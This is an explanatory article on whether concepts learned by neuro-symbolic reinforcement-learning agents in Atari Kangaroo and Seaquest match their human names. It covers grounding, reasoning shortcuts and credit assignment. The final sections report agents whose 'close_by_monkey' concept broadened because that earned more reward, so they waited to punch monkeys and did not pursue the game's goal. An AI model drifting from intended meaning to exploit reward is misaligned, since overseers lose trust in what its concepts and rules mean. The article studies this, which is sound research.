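# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent's learned concepts mean what people intend

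## What a learned concept is and what it means for it to match a human one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward). Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one round of a video game. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes a state and gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The agent learns only from the rewards, since nobody shows it the correct action for a given state.

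Some agents choose their actions using concepts, which are properties or relations that an agent represents and a person could name, such as "left of" or "on the ladder". A person can read, check and correct a rule like "go right if the player is left of a ladder" much more easily than the raw weights of a neural network. But this only helps if the words in the rule mean what the reader takes them to mean. When an agent has learned from reward which situations "on the ladder" covers, the name is no evidence that it covers the right ones. Rößler (2025), in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Atari game Kangaroo and found that in some runs this concept had come closer to "on the ladder two floors above". When a learned concept holds for objects or situations other than those its name suggests, this is called concept misalignment.

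### From a list of objects to an action

In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders from platform to platform to reach a captured joey at the top, while monkeys get in the way and throw coconuts. An agent can apply a rule about ladders only if its input identifies the ladders. Agents that follow rules therefore work from an object-centric state, which lists the objects in the scene with their types and positions, rather than from pixels. In Rößler's set-up, the list for Kangaroo has room for 49 objects. Each entry has four numbers, which give whether the object is present, its horizontal and vertical positions, and its orientation or some other value, depending on the type of object. The tool OCAtari produces the list by reading the game's memory, so the agent doesn't have to learn what a ladder looks like.

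The rule for going right then reads:

`right_ladder() :- left_of_ladder(player, Ladder)`

The sign `:-` means "if". The action is on its left, and the condition for taking that action is on its right. The condition consists of one predicate, which is the named symbol for a concept in a rule. A predicate can be true, false or partly true of particular objects. `Ladder` with a capital letter is a variable that can stand for any ladder in the scene. The ladder it stands for is called the reference object, and "left of" is judged relative to it.

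A separate part of the agent, the valuation function, assigns the predicate a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). It takes the horizontal offset between the player and one ladder, divided by the screen width, and the vertical offset, divided by the screen height. In Rößler's agents it is a small neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and one output. Because it receives only offsets, moving the player and the ladder together does not change the truth value.

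Concepts can be partly true because of how the network is trained. The training algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the probability of an action, then adjusts the weights slightly in the better direction. If a concept could only be true or false, a small change in a weight would have no effect until the concept flipped, so the algorithm couldn't tell which way to adjust the weight. The algorithm can compute the effect of a small change when the concept's value can move from 0.6 to 0.65.

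Kangaroo has three ladders, so the valuation function runs three times. Suppose it returns 0.9 for the ladder on the player's own platform and 0.1 and 0.05 for the other two. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The rule applies if the player is left of *any* ladder, so the agent needs an "or" that works on partial truths. One candidate, the probabilistic sum, tends to overshoot: two values of 0.5 give 0.75. Rößler uses a smooth approximation of the maximum instead,

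or(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ γ · log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ)),

with γ set to 0.01. Two values of 0.5 then give about 0.51, and the three ladders give 0.9, practically the value of the highest one. What goes on to the next step is that single number, without any record of which ladder produced it.

Two other rules compete with this one, "go left if right of a ladder" and "go up if on a ladder". Say both come out at 0.1. To get probabilities, the agent multiplies each rule's truth value by the rule's weight, applies the exponential function, and divides by the sum over all the rules. With weights of 1, the probability of going right is

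e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.53,

against roughly 0.24 for each of the other actions. That is a mild preference for a fairly clear case, and it follows from the arithmetic: truth values never exceed 1, so with small weights the choice stays soft. With weights of 5, the same truth values would send the player right about 96 percent of the time.

Rules can also have several conditions. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, the system on which Rößler built, give a Kangaroo rule with two: go right if the player is left of a ladder *and* on the same floor as it. Their "and" is multiplication. In their worked example the player is on the ladder's floor to degree 0.9, on the ladder to degree 0.3 and right of it to degree 0.8. Going up therefore scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and walking towards the ladder scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. (The text calls the second action "right", which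 must be a slip, since the paper's own rule sends a player who is right of the ladder to the left.)

It matters which of these parts training produces. People, sometimes with a language model's help, fix the list of predicates and the rules. For BlendRL, a language model wrote the rules from short English instructions. The valuation functions were also fixed code, written by a language model according to the BlendRL paper and by human experts according to Rößler. On the logic side, training adjusted only the weights of the rules. In Rößler's agents, and in those that Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) developed from the same work in *GRAIL*, the rules stay as given, but the valuation functions for spatial predicates start as untrained networks and acquire their content from reward, with some guidance from a language model. So a person chose the word `left_of_ladder` and its place in the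 rule, while training determined where it holds.

These rules are only half of such an agent. The other half is an ordinary neural network that works from pixels and handles quick reactions such as dodging a coconut. A blending weight β between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

action probabilities = β · (neural policy) + (1 − β) · (rule-based policy).

The neural half has no predicates, and many agents are entirely neural. The network in Rößler's agents takes the last four game frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, condenses them into 512 unlabelled numbers, and uses those to compute a score for each of 18 actions. If the network represents "left of the ladder" in some form, the concept lies in the pattern of these numbers, which are the network's hidden activations. A researcher has to search for it, usually with a probe, a small model that learns to detect a concept from an agent's internal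 activations. Concept bottleneck agents are an intermediate case, because their designers route the information for each decision through a layer of named concepts.

### Grounding

Grounding is the link between a predicate and the things in the world it holds for. In agents like those above, the valuation function supplies that link. Without it, `left_of_ladder` would be only a string of characters, even though an English speaker could read a meaning into it.

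The idea goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself. Such systems manipulate tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shape. People can interpret the tokens, but Harnad called that interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings in our own heads. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters the learner cannot read. This is very hard for someone who already has a language and some knowledge of the world, and Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language. He proposed connecting the elementary symbols to learned detectors, which pick out the features that distinguish members of a category from anything they might be confused with, such as horses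 from mules and donkeys. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) interprets Harnad as seeking intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on an outside interpreter, and as criticizing only symbolic AI. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) treats the problem as ill-posed because it assumes a mistaken picture of what symbols are, and cites a paper by Steels, who declares the problem solved in its title.

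Testing an agent that plays Kangaroo does not require settling that dispute. A valuation function is roughly the kind of detector Harnad proposed. It takes measurements of the scene and returns a degree of membership in a concept. The remaining question is narrower and more practical, which is whether the detector picks out what people mean by its name.

### Extension and identity

A predicate's extension is the set of cases in which it holds. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) describe concepts this way in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, where "left" grounds to all pairs of objects (A, B) such that A is left of B. With soft truth values, the set has no sharp boundary, so a tester who wants a definite set has to choose a cut-off, such as 0.5.

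A predicate also has an identity, which is whatever makes this particular symbol the one for "left". An agent can get either the extension or the identity wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each, using models that learn from correct final answers, though the same problem can arise when an agent learns from reward. In the first, a driving model must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It can learn a `red_light` concept that switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, and still stop whenever it should. The concept's extension is too wide. In the second, a model adds two digits, with ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. It may use the first ten for the right digit and the second ten for the left, and still get every sum right. Each predicate then has an extension that a person could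 name, but it has the wrong name. Both are reasoning shortcuts, unintended assignments of meanings to concepts that still yield correct final outputs. Marconato and colleagues point out that this surprises people because in ordinary logic programming the programmer writes both the name and the meaning, so the two agree.

Shindo and colleagues make the same point about space in the GRAIL paper, writing that nothing intrinsic to learning prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped. That is true of a valuation function by itself, but in Kangaroo the rules are fixed, and `left_of_ladder` leads to going right. An agent that had cleanly swapped the two predicates would walk away from every ladder and get no reward for doing so. A predicate's place in a rule therefore partly constrains what it can mean. The digits lack this constraint because a sum is the same in either order.

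Even so, the rule ties the predicate only to situations where going right is useful. On an unbroken platform, "left of the ladder" and "somewhere from which walking right leads to the ladder" hold at the same positions, so no list of cases from that level could distinguish them. If there is a hole in the floor between the player and the ladder, the player is still left of the ladder but can no longer reach it by walking right.

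### One name, several human meanings

To judge whether a learned concept matches the human one, a tester needs to know what people mean by it, and for spatial words that depends on the task. Shindo and colleagues compare "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only when standing on the same platform, because the player can't reach a ladder on another floor by walking sideways. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine freely through the water to pick up divers, so "left of" a diver depends only on horizontal position. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, and "left of the flags" means left of the midpoint between the next two flags, which is a point computed from two objects rather than the position of either one.

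The meaning of "left of" can differ even between rules for the same game. BlendRL's rule for Kangaroo has a separate predicate for "on the same floor", so its "left of" can be purely horizontal. Rößler's rule has no such predicate, so its `left_of_ladder` must also require being on the same platform. A function that correctly grounds "left of" in BlendRL's rule would therefore be wrong in Rößler's.

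Other concepts are even less definite. For "close by a missile", Rößler asks what distance should count as close, whether horizontal and vertical distance matter equally, and whether distance is even the right measure, given that missiles move. Even "on the ladder" depends on exactly how far the player must overlap the ladder before the game allows climbing, which people without access to the game's code can find out only by trying. A mismatch with a word's dictionary meaning therefore does not by itself show that the learned concept is wrong. The tester first has to write down the intended meaning for that game, allowing for some borderline cases, and then judge the learned function against it.

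### What a test can ask

Once the intended meaning is on paper, researchers can ask three things about a learned concept.

1. Does the concept hold for the right objects? For `left_of_ladder` in Kangaroo, the truth value should be high when the player stands to the left of a ladder on its platform, and low relative to the ladders on other floors.

2. Does it still do so when the scene changes? Rößler's agents play the first level over and over, so the ladders always stand in the same places and the player meets only some of the possible arrangements. A valuation function can be correct in all of those and wrong as soon as someone moves a ladder.

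3. Does the agent act on it? A well-grounded predicate has no influence if the weight of its rule is close to zero, or if the blending weight hands nearly every decision to the neural policy. The reverse also happens: an agent can rely heavily on a predicate that holds for the wrong ladder.

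## Why reward alone does not settle what a predicate means

The valuation function for `on_ladder` never receives an example of a player on a ladder. Its weights change only in response to reward. The training algorithm credits the reward to actions, passes each action's credit to its rule, and divides the rule's share among the ladders. `on_ladder` can acquire a wrong meaning in this last step.

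### From a reward to a single ladder

Rößler first trains the rule-based half of the agent alone, in a simplified version of Kangaroo with no enemies or falling coconuts. Each episode starts on the middle or upper floor, and the player earns a reward only by reaching the joey. The weights of the rules stay fixed, so the policy can improve only by changing its valuation functions.

Reaching the joey takes many actions, and the algorithm has to assign credit to each one. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. When the outcome is better than this estimate, the actions that led to it get a positive score, called the advantage, and become more likely. With Rößler's settings, the credit shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 for each step back in time. Early in training, before the critic can anticipate the reward, an action 11 steps before the end therefore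 gets about half the credit of the last one, and an action 50 steps before the end gets about 5 percent. This fits Rößler's account that training first reinforces the last moves before the joey, which are walking right to a ladder and climbing it.

The credit then passes from the action to its rule. To make going right more likely, training raises the truth value of the rule for going right and lowers those of the competing rules. In the earlier illustration, where the three actions had probabilities of 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24, the logarithm of the probability of going right (the quantity the algorithm works with) rises at a rate of 0.47 with the truth value of its own rule and falls at a rate of 0.24 with that of each competing rule. So far, the assignment of credit is unambiguous because each rule belongs to exactly one action.

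The ambiguity comes with the ladders. Suppose that `on_ladder` currently has a truth value of 0.5 for ladder A, 0.2 for ladder B and 0.1 for ladder C, and that climbing has just paid off. The rule for going up holds if the player is on *any* ladder, so its truth value should rise. The algorithm computes how strongly each ladder's value would raise it. With the probabilistic sum as the "or",

or(v₁, v₂, v₃) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃),

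the derivative with respect to one ladder's value is the product of (1 − v) over the *other* ladders. For ladder A that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, for ladder B it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for ladder C it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The ladder with the highest value gets the strongest push, because the values of the others leave the most room for it.

| Form of "or" | Ladder A (0.5) | Ladder B (0.2) | Ladder C (0.1) |
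|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic sum | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth maximum, γ = 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The valuation network widens the gap further because its last operation is a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope at output v is v(1 − v), which is steepest at v = 0.5 and flattens towards either end. After multiplication by this slope, the probabilistic sum's gradients with respect to the network's raw outputs are 0.18, 0.07 and 0.04, so ladder A's gradient is about five times ladder C's.

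With a maximum, the current favourite gets everything. Rößler's agents use the smooth maximum, where each ladder's share of the push is

exp(vᵢ/γ) / (exp(v₁/γ) + exp(v₂/γ) + exp(v₃/γ)).

With γ at 0.01, this is practically a maximum unless two values lie within a few hundredths of each other. A larger γ would spread the gradient more evenly across the values, but the "or" would exceed the highest value by more.

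These formulas contain only the current truth values, which are close to arbitrary at the start of training, and not the position of the ladder the player climbed. An untrained network might return 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49 for the three ladders. The shares are then 84, 11 and 4 percent, and a few updates in the same direction turn the small lead into a large one. Rößler points out that this amplifies a misalignment once the concept has become linked to the wrong ladder.

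When an action turns out worse than expected, the same formulas apply with the sign reversed, so the favourite loses most. Training can therefore correct a wrong favourite, provided that the player also gets into situations where the wrong meaning leads to a bad action.

### Three meanings, and the states that tell them apart

Rößler works through an example of such a correction. The example describes each state by the player's offsets from the three ladders, first horizontal and then vertical. Each offset is the player's position minus the ladder's.

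| State | Offset from ladder 1 | Offset from ladder 2 | Offset from ladder 3 | Is the player on a ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | (0, 100) | (100, 50) | (0, 0) | yes, on ladder 3 |
| s2 | (−100, 150) | (0, 100) | (−100, 50) | no |
| s3 | (100, 50) | (200, 0) | (100, −50) | no |

Say that the agent climbs in state s and this pays off. `On_ladder` should then come out true in s, and it will if the valuation function gives a high value at any one of the three offsets in that row. In the game's coordinates, vertical positions grow downwards. The three candidate meanings are therefore:

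- (0, 100): the ladder is two floors up, directly above the player;
- (100, 50): the ladder is one floor up, on the left;
- (0, 0): the player is on the ladder.

Only the meaning at (0, 0) fits the name, but all three meanings, and any combination of them, are equally good for state s.

State s2 rules out (0, 100), because there the player has exactly that offset from ladder 2 but is not on any ladder. A function that is high at (0, 100) would wrongly lead the agent to climb. State s3 rules out (100, 50) in the same way, through ladder 1, which leaves only (0, 0). An agent that has learned how to behave in all three states can thus work out which ladder it was on in s without being told.

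The example assumes the agent is certain that the player was on no ladder in s2 and s3, but reward usually doesn't provide that certainty. The simplified Kangaroo has no negative rewards, so a useless attempt to climb only wastes time. Evidence against a wrong meaning is therefore weaker than evidence for it. Rößler adds that the reward signal may be too noisy to identify the right objects even when the agent visits enough different states.

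Such states may also be impossible in the game. The three rows fit a single arrangement of ladders, in which ladder 3 is the lowest, ladder 2 is one floor higher and 100 units to the left, and ladder 1 is directly above ladder 3 at the top. In that arrangement, s2 would put the player a floor below the lowest ladder, where Kangaroo has no platform. If the units are pixels, s3 would put the player beyond the right edge of the screen, which is 160 pixels wide. Rößler calls the example simplified and theoretical, and warns that in a game as static as Kangaroo the agent may be able to reach too few states.

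With the ladders fixed in these places, `on_ladder` can even be wrong everywhere without causing a wrong action. For example, it could hold at only three offsets: (0, 100), (−100, 50) and (100, −50). The player is at (0, 100) from the top ladder when on the lowest ladder, at (−100, 50) from the top ladder when on the middle one, and at (100, −50) from the middle ladder when on the top one. Any other combination of ladder and offset would put the player off the screen or under the ground. The rule for going up is therefore true exactly when the player is on a ladder, but the predicate never holds for that ladder. No reward, however frequent, could distinguish this function from the correct one as long as the ladders stay where they are.

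### Training on reward alone

Rößler trained agents without the alignment loss, a penalty that keeps each valuation function close to a definition written by a language model, and left all other settings unchanged. Each game had three runs with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and the other chance events of training.

In Kangaroo, none of the three agents grounded the ladder predicates correctly. All had learned that climbing the top ladder was a good idea, but not that the player was on that ladder when climbing it. In some runs `on_ladder` came closer to "on the ladder two floors above", and in others to "on the ladder one floor above on the opposite side". These correspond to (0, 100) and (100, 50) in the example. The errors differed from seed to seed, as one would expect if small initial differences decide which ladder becomes the favourite.

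With the resulting policies, all three agents reached the joey when they started on the upper floor, and one also reached it from the middle floor. They failed elsewhere because a meaning that works beside the top ladder can lead to the wrong action beside another ladder.

Shindo and colleagues report returns on the simplified games for agents trained this way, averaged over three seeds with 100 episodes each. For these results, they switched off the neural half of the rule-based agents.

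| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with hand-written valuation functions | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |
| Rules with valuation functions learned from reward alone | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
| Rules with valuation functions learned with an alignment loss (Claude's definitions) | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |
| Neural network only | 1045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 |

In Kangaroo, agents that learned from reward alone got about a third of the return that agents with hand-written functions got, so the wrong meanings reduced their return. The runs with an alignment loss show that the same small network could represent a better meaning, but training on reward alone did not find it.

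The Kangaroo runs had a different problem from the three-offset example, in which a right and a wrong meaning earn the same reward. In Kangaroo, the right meaning would have earned more, but the agents got stuck at a poor local optimum, where no small change improves the result. An agent whose predicates work only on the upper floor seldom reaches the joey from the middle floor. When it fails, it gets no reward for the actions that would have been correct there, so training doesn't shift the truth values towards the ladder on that floor.

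In Seaquest, by contrast, Rößler found that the learned concepts were mostly well grounded. The agents had to collect divers with rules such as "go right if left of a diver", and up to four divers can be on the screen at once, which might be expected to cause more confusion than three ladders. The return of 953 is close to that of the hand-written functions. Adding an alignment loss based on ChatGPT's definitions brought no clear gain, as the agent with this loss scored lower, at 874 ± 40.

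Rößler suggests two reasons. First, the submarine moves freely and the divers come and go, so the agent sees many arrangements, and an offset that looked right by coincidence in one state soon leads to a bad action in another. Second, the number of divers varies. When only one is visible, the "or" has a single input, so the whole update goes to the pair of objects that mattered.

Rößler calls this a hypothesis, and it is plausible, but the games also differ in other ways. For example, `left_of_ladder` must pick out a band on one floor, which is harder to learn than the purely horizontal "left of a diver". Neither Rößler nor Shindo and colleagues report an experiment that would separate these explanations, such as training in Kangaroo with ladders that change places between episodes, or in Seaquest with divers that always appear in the same spots. The contrast between fixed and moving objects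 remains a good guess, but two games with three seeds each are too few to confirm it.

### How "left" and "right" can trade places

Because the rules are fixed, reward discourages a clean swap of "left" and "right". It is less effective against a swap relative to the *wrong* ladder, which Kangaroo's layout makes easy.

If the player in the example is halfway along the upper floor, the top ladder is 50 units to the right, and the middle ladder is one floor down and 50 units to the left. Going right is correct, so reward raises the truth value of "left of some ladder". If the middle ladder happens to be the favourite, `left_of_ladder` comes to hold for that ladder, even though the player is to the right of it.

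The same can happen to `right_of_ladder` on the middle floor, where the player should go left to the middle ladder and the top ladder is one floor up on the right. If the top ladder becomes the favoured one, `right_of_ladder` holds for a ladder to the player's right. Both predicates are then reversed, but the player still walks in the correct direction on both floors.

So a fixed rule determines which action a predicate leads to, but it determines which direction in space the predicate refers to only if the reference object is also right. The constraint is weaker still when two rules lead to the same result. In Kangaroo, one of the rules that set the blending weight gives control to the neural policy when a monkey is close, and another does so when a thrown coconut is close. A good outcome after the switch shows only that at least one of the two conditions should have held. Each predicate's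 function still takes only its own type of object as input, so the two cannot swap meanings completely, but one can become broader and trigger the switch in cases where the other should.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The ladder problem is an example of a more general problem. Marconato and colleagues describe it for models that learn from correct answers, the kind studied in most research on reasoning shortcuts. In these models, a concept extractor, f, turns an input such as a photograph into concepts, and an inference layer, β, applies given rules to those concepts to produce an answer. The training data contain inputs and answers but no labels for the concepts.

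Write f\* and β\* for the true extractor and the true rules. The model fits the data perfectly if and only if

β(f(x)) = β\*(f\*(x))

for all inputs x that occur, apart from a set with probability zero. This condition concerns only the final answers. If β\* gives the same answer for two different combinations of concepts, then an extractor can confuse those combinations and still fit the data perfectly. More data of the same kind does not help, and the result holds even for infinitely many examples.

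An "or" over ladders is a rule of this kind. With three ladders, each assigned true or false, seven of the eight possible combinations make the "or" true.

To state formally what a shortcut is, Marconato and colleagues look at how true concepts end up as learned ones. Let g be a combination of true concepts, and let α(g) be what the model turns it into (in general a probability distribution over combinations). The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if:

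1. α differs from the identity, so that at least one combination does not come out as itself;
2. some extractor that the network is able to learn produces α;
3. β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every combination g that occurs in the data.

In the driving example from the previous section, the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Let α turn "pedestrian, no red light" into "red light, no pedestrian" and leave everything else unchanged. The car must stop in both cases, so all three conditions hold.

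A shortcut does no harm as long as only the answers matter, but it can cause errors when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the same car the rules for an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then drive on in an emergency even with people in the road. Its explanations would be wrong even under the original rules, since it would report a red light whenever it stopped for a pedestrian.

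It is hard to say how often this happens in real applications. Marconato and colleagues list many benchmark tasks in which models trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts, but stress that models will not necessarily learn a shortcut just because one is possible.

### Counting the alternatives

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the problem as a constraint puzzle whose solutions can be counted. In its opening example, a network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into four groups, which should correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data contain only pairs of pictures whose digits add up to 3, either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2.

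A network still gets all these sums right if it reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, if it swaps 0 and 3, or if it makes both swaps. It can also read the pictures of 0 and 3 as 1 and 2, in either order, and the pictures of 1 and 2 as 0 and 3. If each group must get a different digit, 8 of the 24 possible assignments satisfy both constraints. Takemura and colleagues define the number of shortcuts as the number of valid assignments minus one, which is 7 here.

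Labels for a single group can remove many of these at once. Once someone has established that the network reads the "1" group correctly, the "2" group has to be right as well, and only the question of whether 0 and 3 are swapped remains. That leaves 2 valid assignments. (The paper gives 4, which is the correct number if different groups may share a digit.)

Some tasks have shortcuts only if groups may share a digit. Another task in the paper uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If every group must get a different digit, only the intended assignment works. Without that requirement, two others also work. In one of them, a network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. This matters for ladders because nothing in Rößler's agents forces a predicate to match exactly one ladder. A learned function may hold for several ladders or for none of the right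 ones.

The choice of training examples also matters, but it does not always help. In the addition task, including every digit added to itself in the training set forces the network to read each digit correctly, since 1 + 1 = 2 holds only if it reads a 1 as a 1. In the driving task, even a training set with every possible combination of red lights and pedestrians leaves the two concepts interchangeable, because the rule treats them alike.

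Takemura and colleagues also looked for a simple test for shortcuts. One candidate is to swap pairs of concepts in a valid assignment. If a swap ever produces another valid assignment, the task has a shortcut, but a task can also have a shortcut that no swap reveals. Suppose three concepts stand for positions on a dial with three marks, and the constraints require only that the second be one mark clockwise from the first and the third one mark clockwise from the second. Swapping any two breaks a constraint, but moving all three by one mark in the same direction gives another valid assignment, which checking only pairs would miss.

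In general, then, one has to search the alternatives. Takemura and colleagues prove three results about how hard that is:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. If a shortcut exists, a single alternative assignment proves it, and anyone can check that assignment quickly. To prove that none exists, one must exclude every alternative, and no known method does this efficiently for all tasks. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method.
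- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of this type and makes it at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.
- Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard, so again there is no known efficient method that always works.

These results describe the worst case as tasks grow. Ten digits have about 3.6 million one-to-one assignments, which a computer can check one by one, but twenty concepts have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Takemura and colleagues give a search program that always finds a second valid assignment if there is one, and they tested their approach on eight benchmark domains. In many practical cases, the constraints narrow the search enough to make the check feasible.

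For a spatial predicate like `left_of_ladder`, the search space is much larger because the extension covers positions rather than a handful of labels. Rößler compares functions on a 49 by 49 grid of offsets. Even if a predicate could only be true or false at each of those 2401 points, there would be 2²⁴⁰¹ possible extensions. The constraints are also missing, because nobody has written down which action is correct in which state, and the reward determines that only indirectly.

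### From correct answers to reward

The part of this theory that says meanings can remain open applies directly to an agent that learns from reward. If two valuation functions lead to the same action probabilities in every state the agent can reach, they produce the same distribution of episodes and therefore the same expected return, whatever the reward is. The three-offset version of `on_ladder` is an example.

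Reward leaves even more room for alternative meanings than correct answers do. A model trained on correct answers must match each one, but an agent only needs a high return, and two policies can earn the same return with different actions. In Seaquest, for example, a player between two divers can often go to either one first and earn the same return. Meanings that would give different answers in a supervised task can therefore work equally well for an agent.

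Guarantees that the concepts will come out right transfer less easily, because they rest on assumptions that games often violate.

The theory assumes that the concepts contain everything needed to find the answer. Rößler's simplified Kangaroo nearly meets this assumption, since the player only has to find and climb ladders. In the full game, the best action may be to punch a monkey or dodge a coconut, and no predicate in the movement rules covers either. Rößler therefore removed the enemies before training these predicates.

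Two other common assumptions can fail. The first is that each input has one definite set of true concepts, but a vague concept such as "close by a missile" has no definite truth value in borderline cases. The second is that each set of concepts has one correct answer, but a player between two divers is left of one and right of the other, and has good reason to go either way.

Reward can correct a predicate's meaning only if the rules are correct and fixed, as they are in Rößler's first stage of training. Once training can also adjust the rules' weights, it can lower the weight of a rule that uses a badly grounded predicate, which removes the pressure to correct the predicate's meaning.

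An agent's training data also depend on what it has learned, because its predicates determine its policy and its policy determines which states it visits. The set of situations in the third condition of the definition can therefore change during training, whereas it is fixed for a supervised model, which gets the same photographs whatever it has learned. As the agent improves, it may reach a new floor where a wrong meaning fails, or it may settle into a routine that avoids every state in which the error would show. This means a function can count as a shortcut at one point in training and not at another.

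Finally, the definition of a reasoning shortcut applies only to models that fit their data perfectly. The Kangaroo agents trained on reward alone were far from the best possible return, so their misaligned predicates were not reasoning shortcuts by this definition. Even a proof that a game has no shortcuts would not have ruled out this misalignment. It would show that every wrong meaning reduces the return, but training can still stop at one of them.

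## When a different meaning earns more reward

In the cases so far, the wrong meaning earned no more reward than the right one. But a different meaning can earn more, and then training that works as designed moves the concept away from what its name means.

The remedy depends on whether the unintended meaning earns the same reward as the intended one or more. If both earn the same, a weak extra training signal can steer the agent towards the intended meaning without lowering its return. If the unintended meaning earns more, every correction lowers the return, and longer training tends to move the concept further from what its name means.

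To find out which failure has occurred, a researcher could replace one learned valuation function with the intended one, retrain the rest of the agent, and compare the returns. Neither Rößler nor Shindo and colleagues report such a comparison for a single predicate. They compare agents whose spatial predicates are all hand-written with agents whose spatial predicates are all learned, so it is hard to say how much any one predicate contributed.

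### A concept that breaks ties

The first case comes from the simplified Seaquest, which has no enemies and rewards the agent only for a rescue, which means bringing six divers to the surface. In agents trained with Claude's definitions as a guide, Rößler found that `left_of_diver` and `higher_than_diver` had lower truth values than their opposites, `right_of_diver` and `deeper_than_diver`.

This makes a difference when the submarine is between two divers, where the rules for going right and going left compete. Suppose both predicates have a hypothetical truth value of 0.9. The two actions are then equally likely, and the submarine may keep switching direction. If `left_of_diver` instead has a hypothetical value of only 0.6, the agent goes left in 57 percent of the steps in which it picks one of the two directions when the rule weights are 1, and in 82 percent when they are 5. The preference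 lasts until the submarine reaches the diver on the left. The weaker `higher_than_diver` likewise makes the agent favour the diver above.

Rößler credits this decisiveness for the agents' results. They made 23.56 ± 4.06 rescues per episode, compared with 20.52 for the hand-written concepts and 20.76 ± 1.03 for agents guided by ChatGPT's definitions.

The gain is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs. The baseline return, for the hand-written concepts, also differs between publications. Rößler reports 863, while Shindo and colleagues report 983 in the GRAIL paper, about the same as for the learned concepts. In Rößler's figures, each rescue corresponds to a return of about 42, so a return of 983 would mean roughly 23 rescues and almost no gap between the learned and hand-written concepts.

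Rößler also doubts that the agents learned the preference from reward, because the ones guided by ChatGPT did not develop it. Claude's definition of `left_of_diver` drops so steeply with distance that it hardly covers divers farther to the right. The low values may be left over from the alignment with this definition. However, `higher_than_diver` also became weaker, which counts against this explanation because Rößler describes Claude's other definitions as similar to the hand-written ones.

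An experiment could show whether reward or Claude's definition caused the imbalance. The submarine earns more reward by having some preference, but preferring the diver on either side breaks ties equally well. If reward caused the imbalance, training with different random seeds should therefore produce preferences for different sides. If Claude's definition caused it, mirroring the definition should reverse the preference. Neither publication reports such a test.

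The meaning of `left_of_diver` may not even have changed. With a cut-off of 0.5, a value of 0.6 still counts as true, so the concept can still be true in the same situations. The lower value expresses a priority, because the agent multiplies the truth value by the rule's weight. Lowering the truth value from 0.9 to 0.6 has the same effect as lowering the weight from 1 to 0.67. Rößler kept the rule weights fixed at this stage, so training could store a preference only in the concepts. Someone who reads "left of diver: 0.6" will probably take it for a borderline case, even when the submarine is plainly to the left of the diver.

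### A monkey one floor up

In the full version of Kangaroo, the rule `neural_agent() :- close_by_monkey(player, Monkey)` gives control to the neural policy, which can punch and dodge. The hand-written definition of `close_by_monkey` holds only for monkeys on the player's own floor, as do those by Claude and ChatGPT. This is sensible because a monkey on another floor cannot attack. The definition that Rößler's agents learned also held for monkeys one floor up.

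The agents had learned to walk to the far right and wait for the next monkey to climb down. New monkeys keep appearing at the top right, and each punch earns a reward. While the player waits, the wider meaning keeps the neural policy in control. Rößler observed that the neural policy's share dropped to one half when there were no monkeys in the scene. With the narrower meaning, the same would presumably happen whenever the only monkey was still upstairs, and the movement rules would start to pull the player towards a ladder.

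The rewards in this stage were meant to prevent such behaviour. The agent got 20 for reaching the joey and only 1 for anything else that scores. But each step of delay reduces the value of a future reward by 1 percent, so reaching a joey 300 steps away is worth about as much as a single punch now (20 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1).

The predicate for thrown coconuts, by contrast, stayed close to the language models' definitions. Rößler explains that the agents defeated the monkeys before the animals could throw anything, so this predicate never applied. Its closeness to those definitions is therefore no evidence that reward supports the intended meaning.

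Training in two stages does not protect `close_by_monkey` either. In the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues write that freezing the concepts after the first stage "prevents concept drift under short-term reward pressure". This applies to the ladder and diver predicates, but the agent learns the predicates that decide when the neural policy takes over in the second stage, when it can already earn points for punching.

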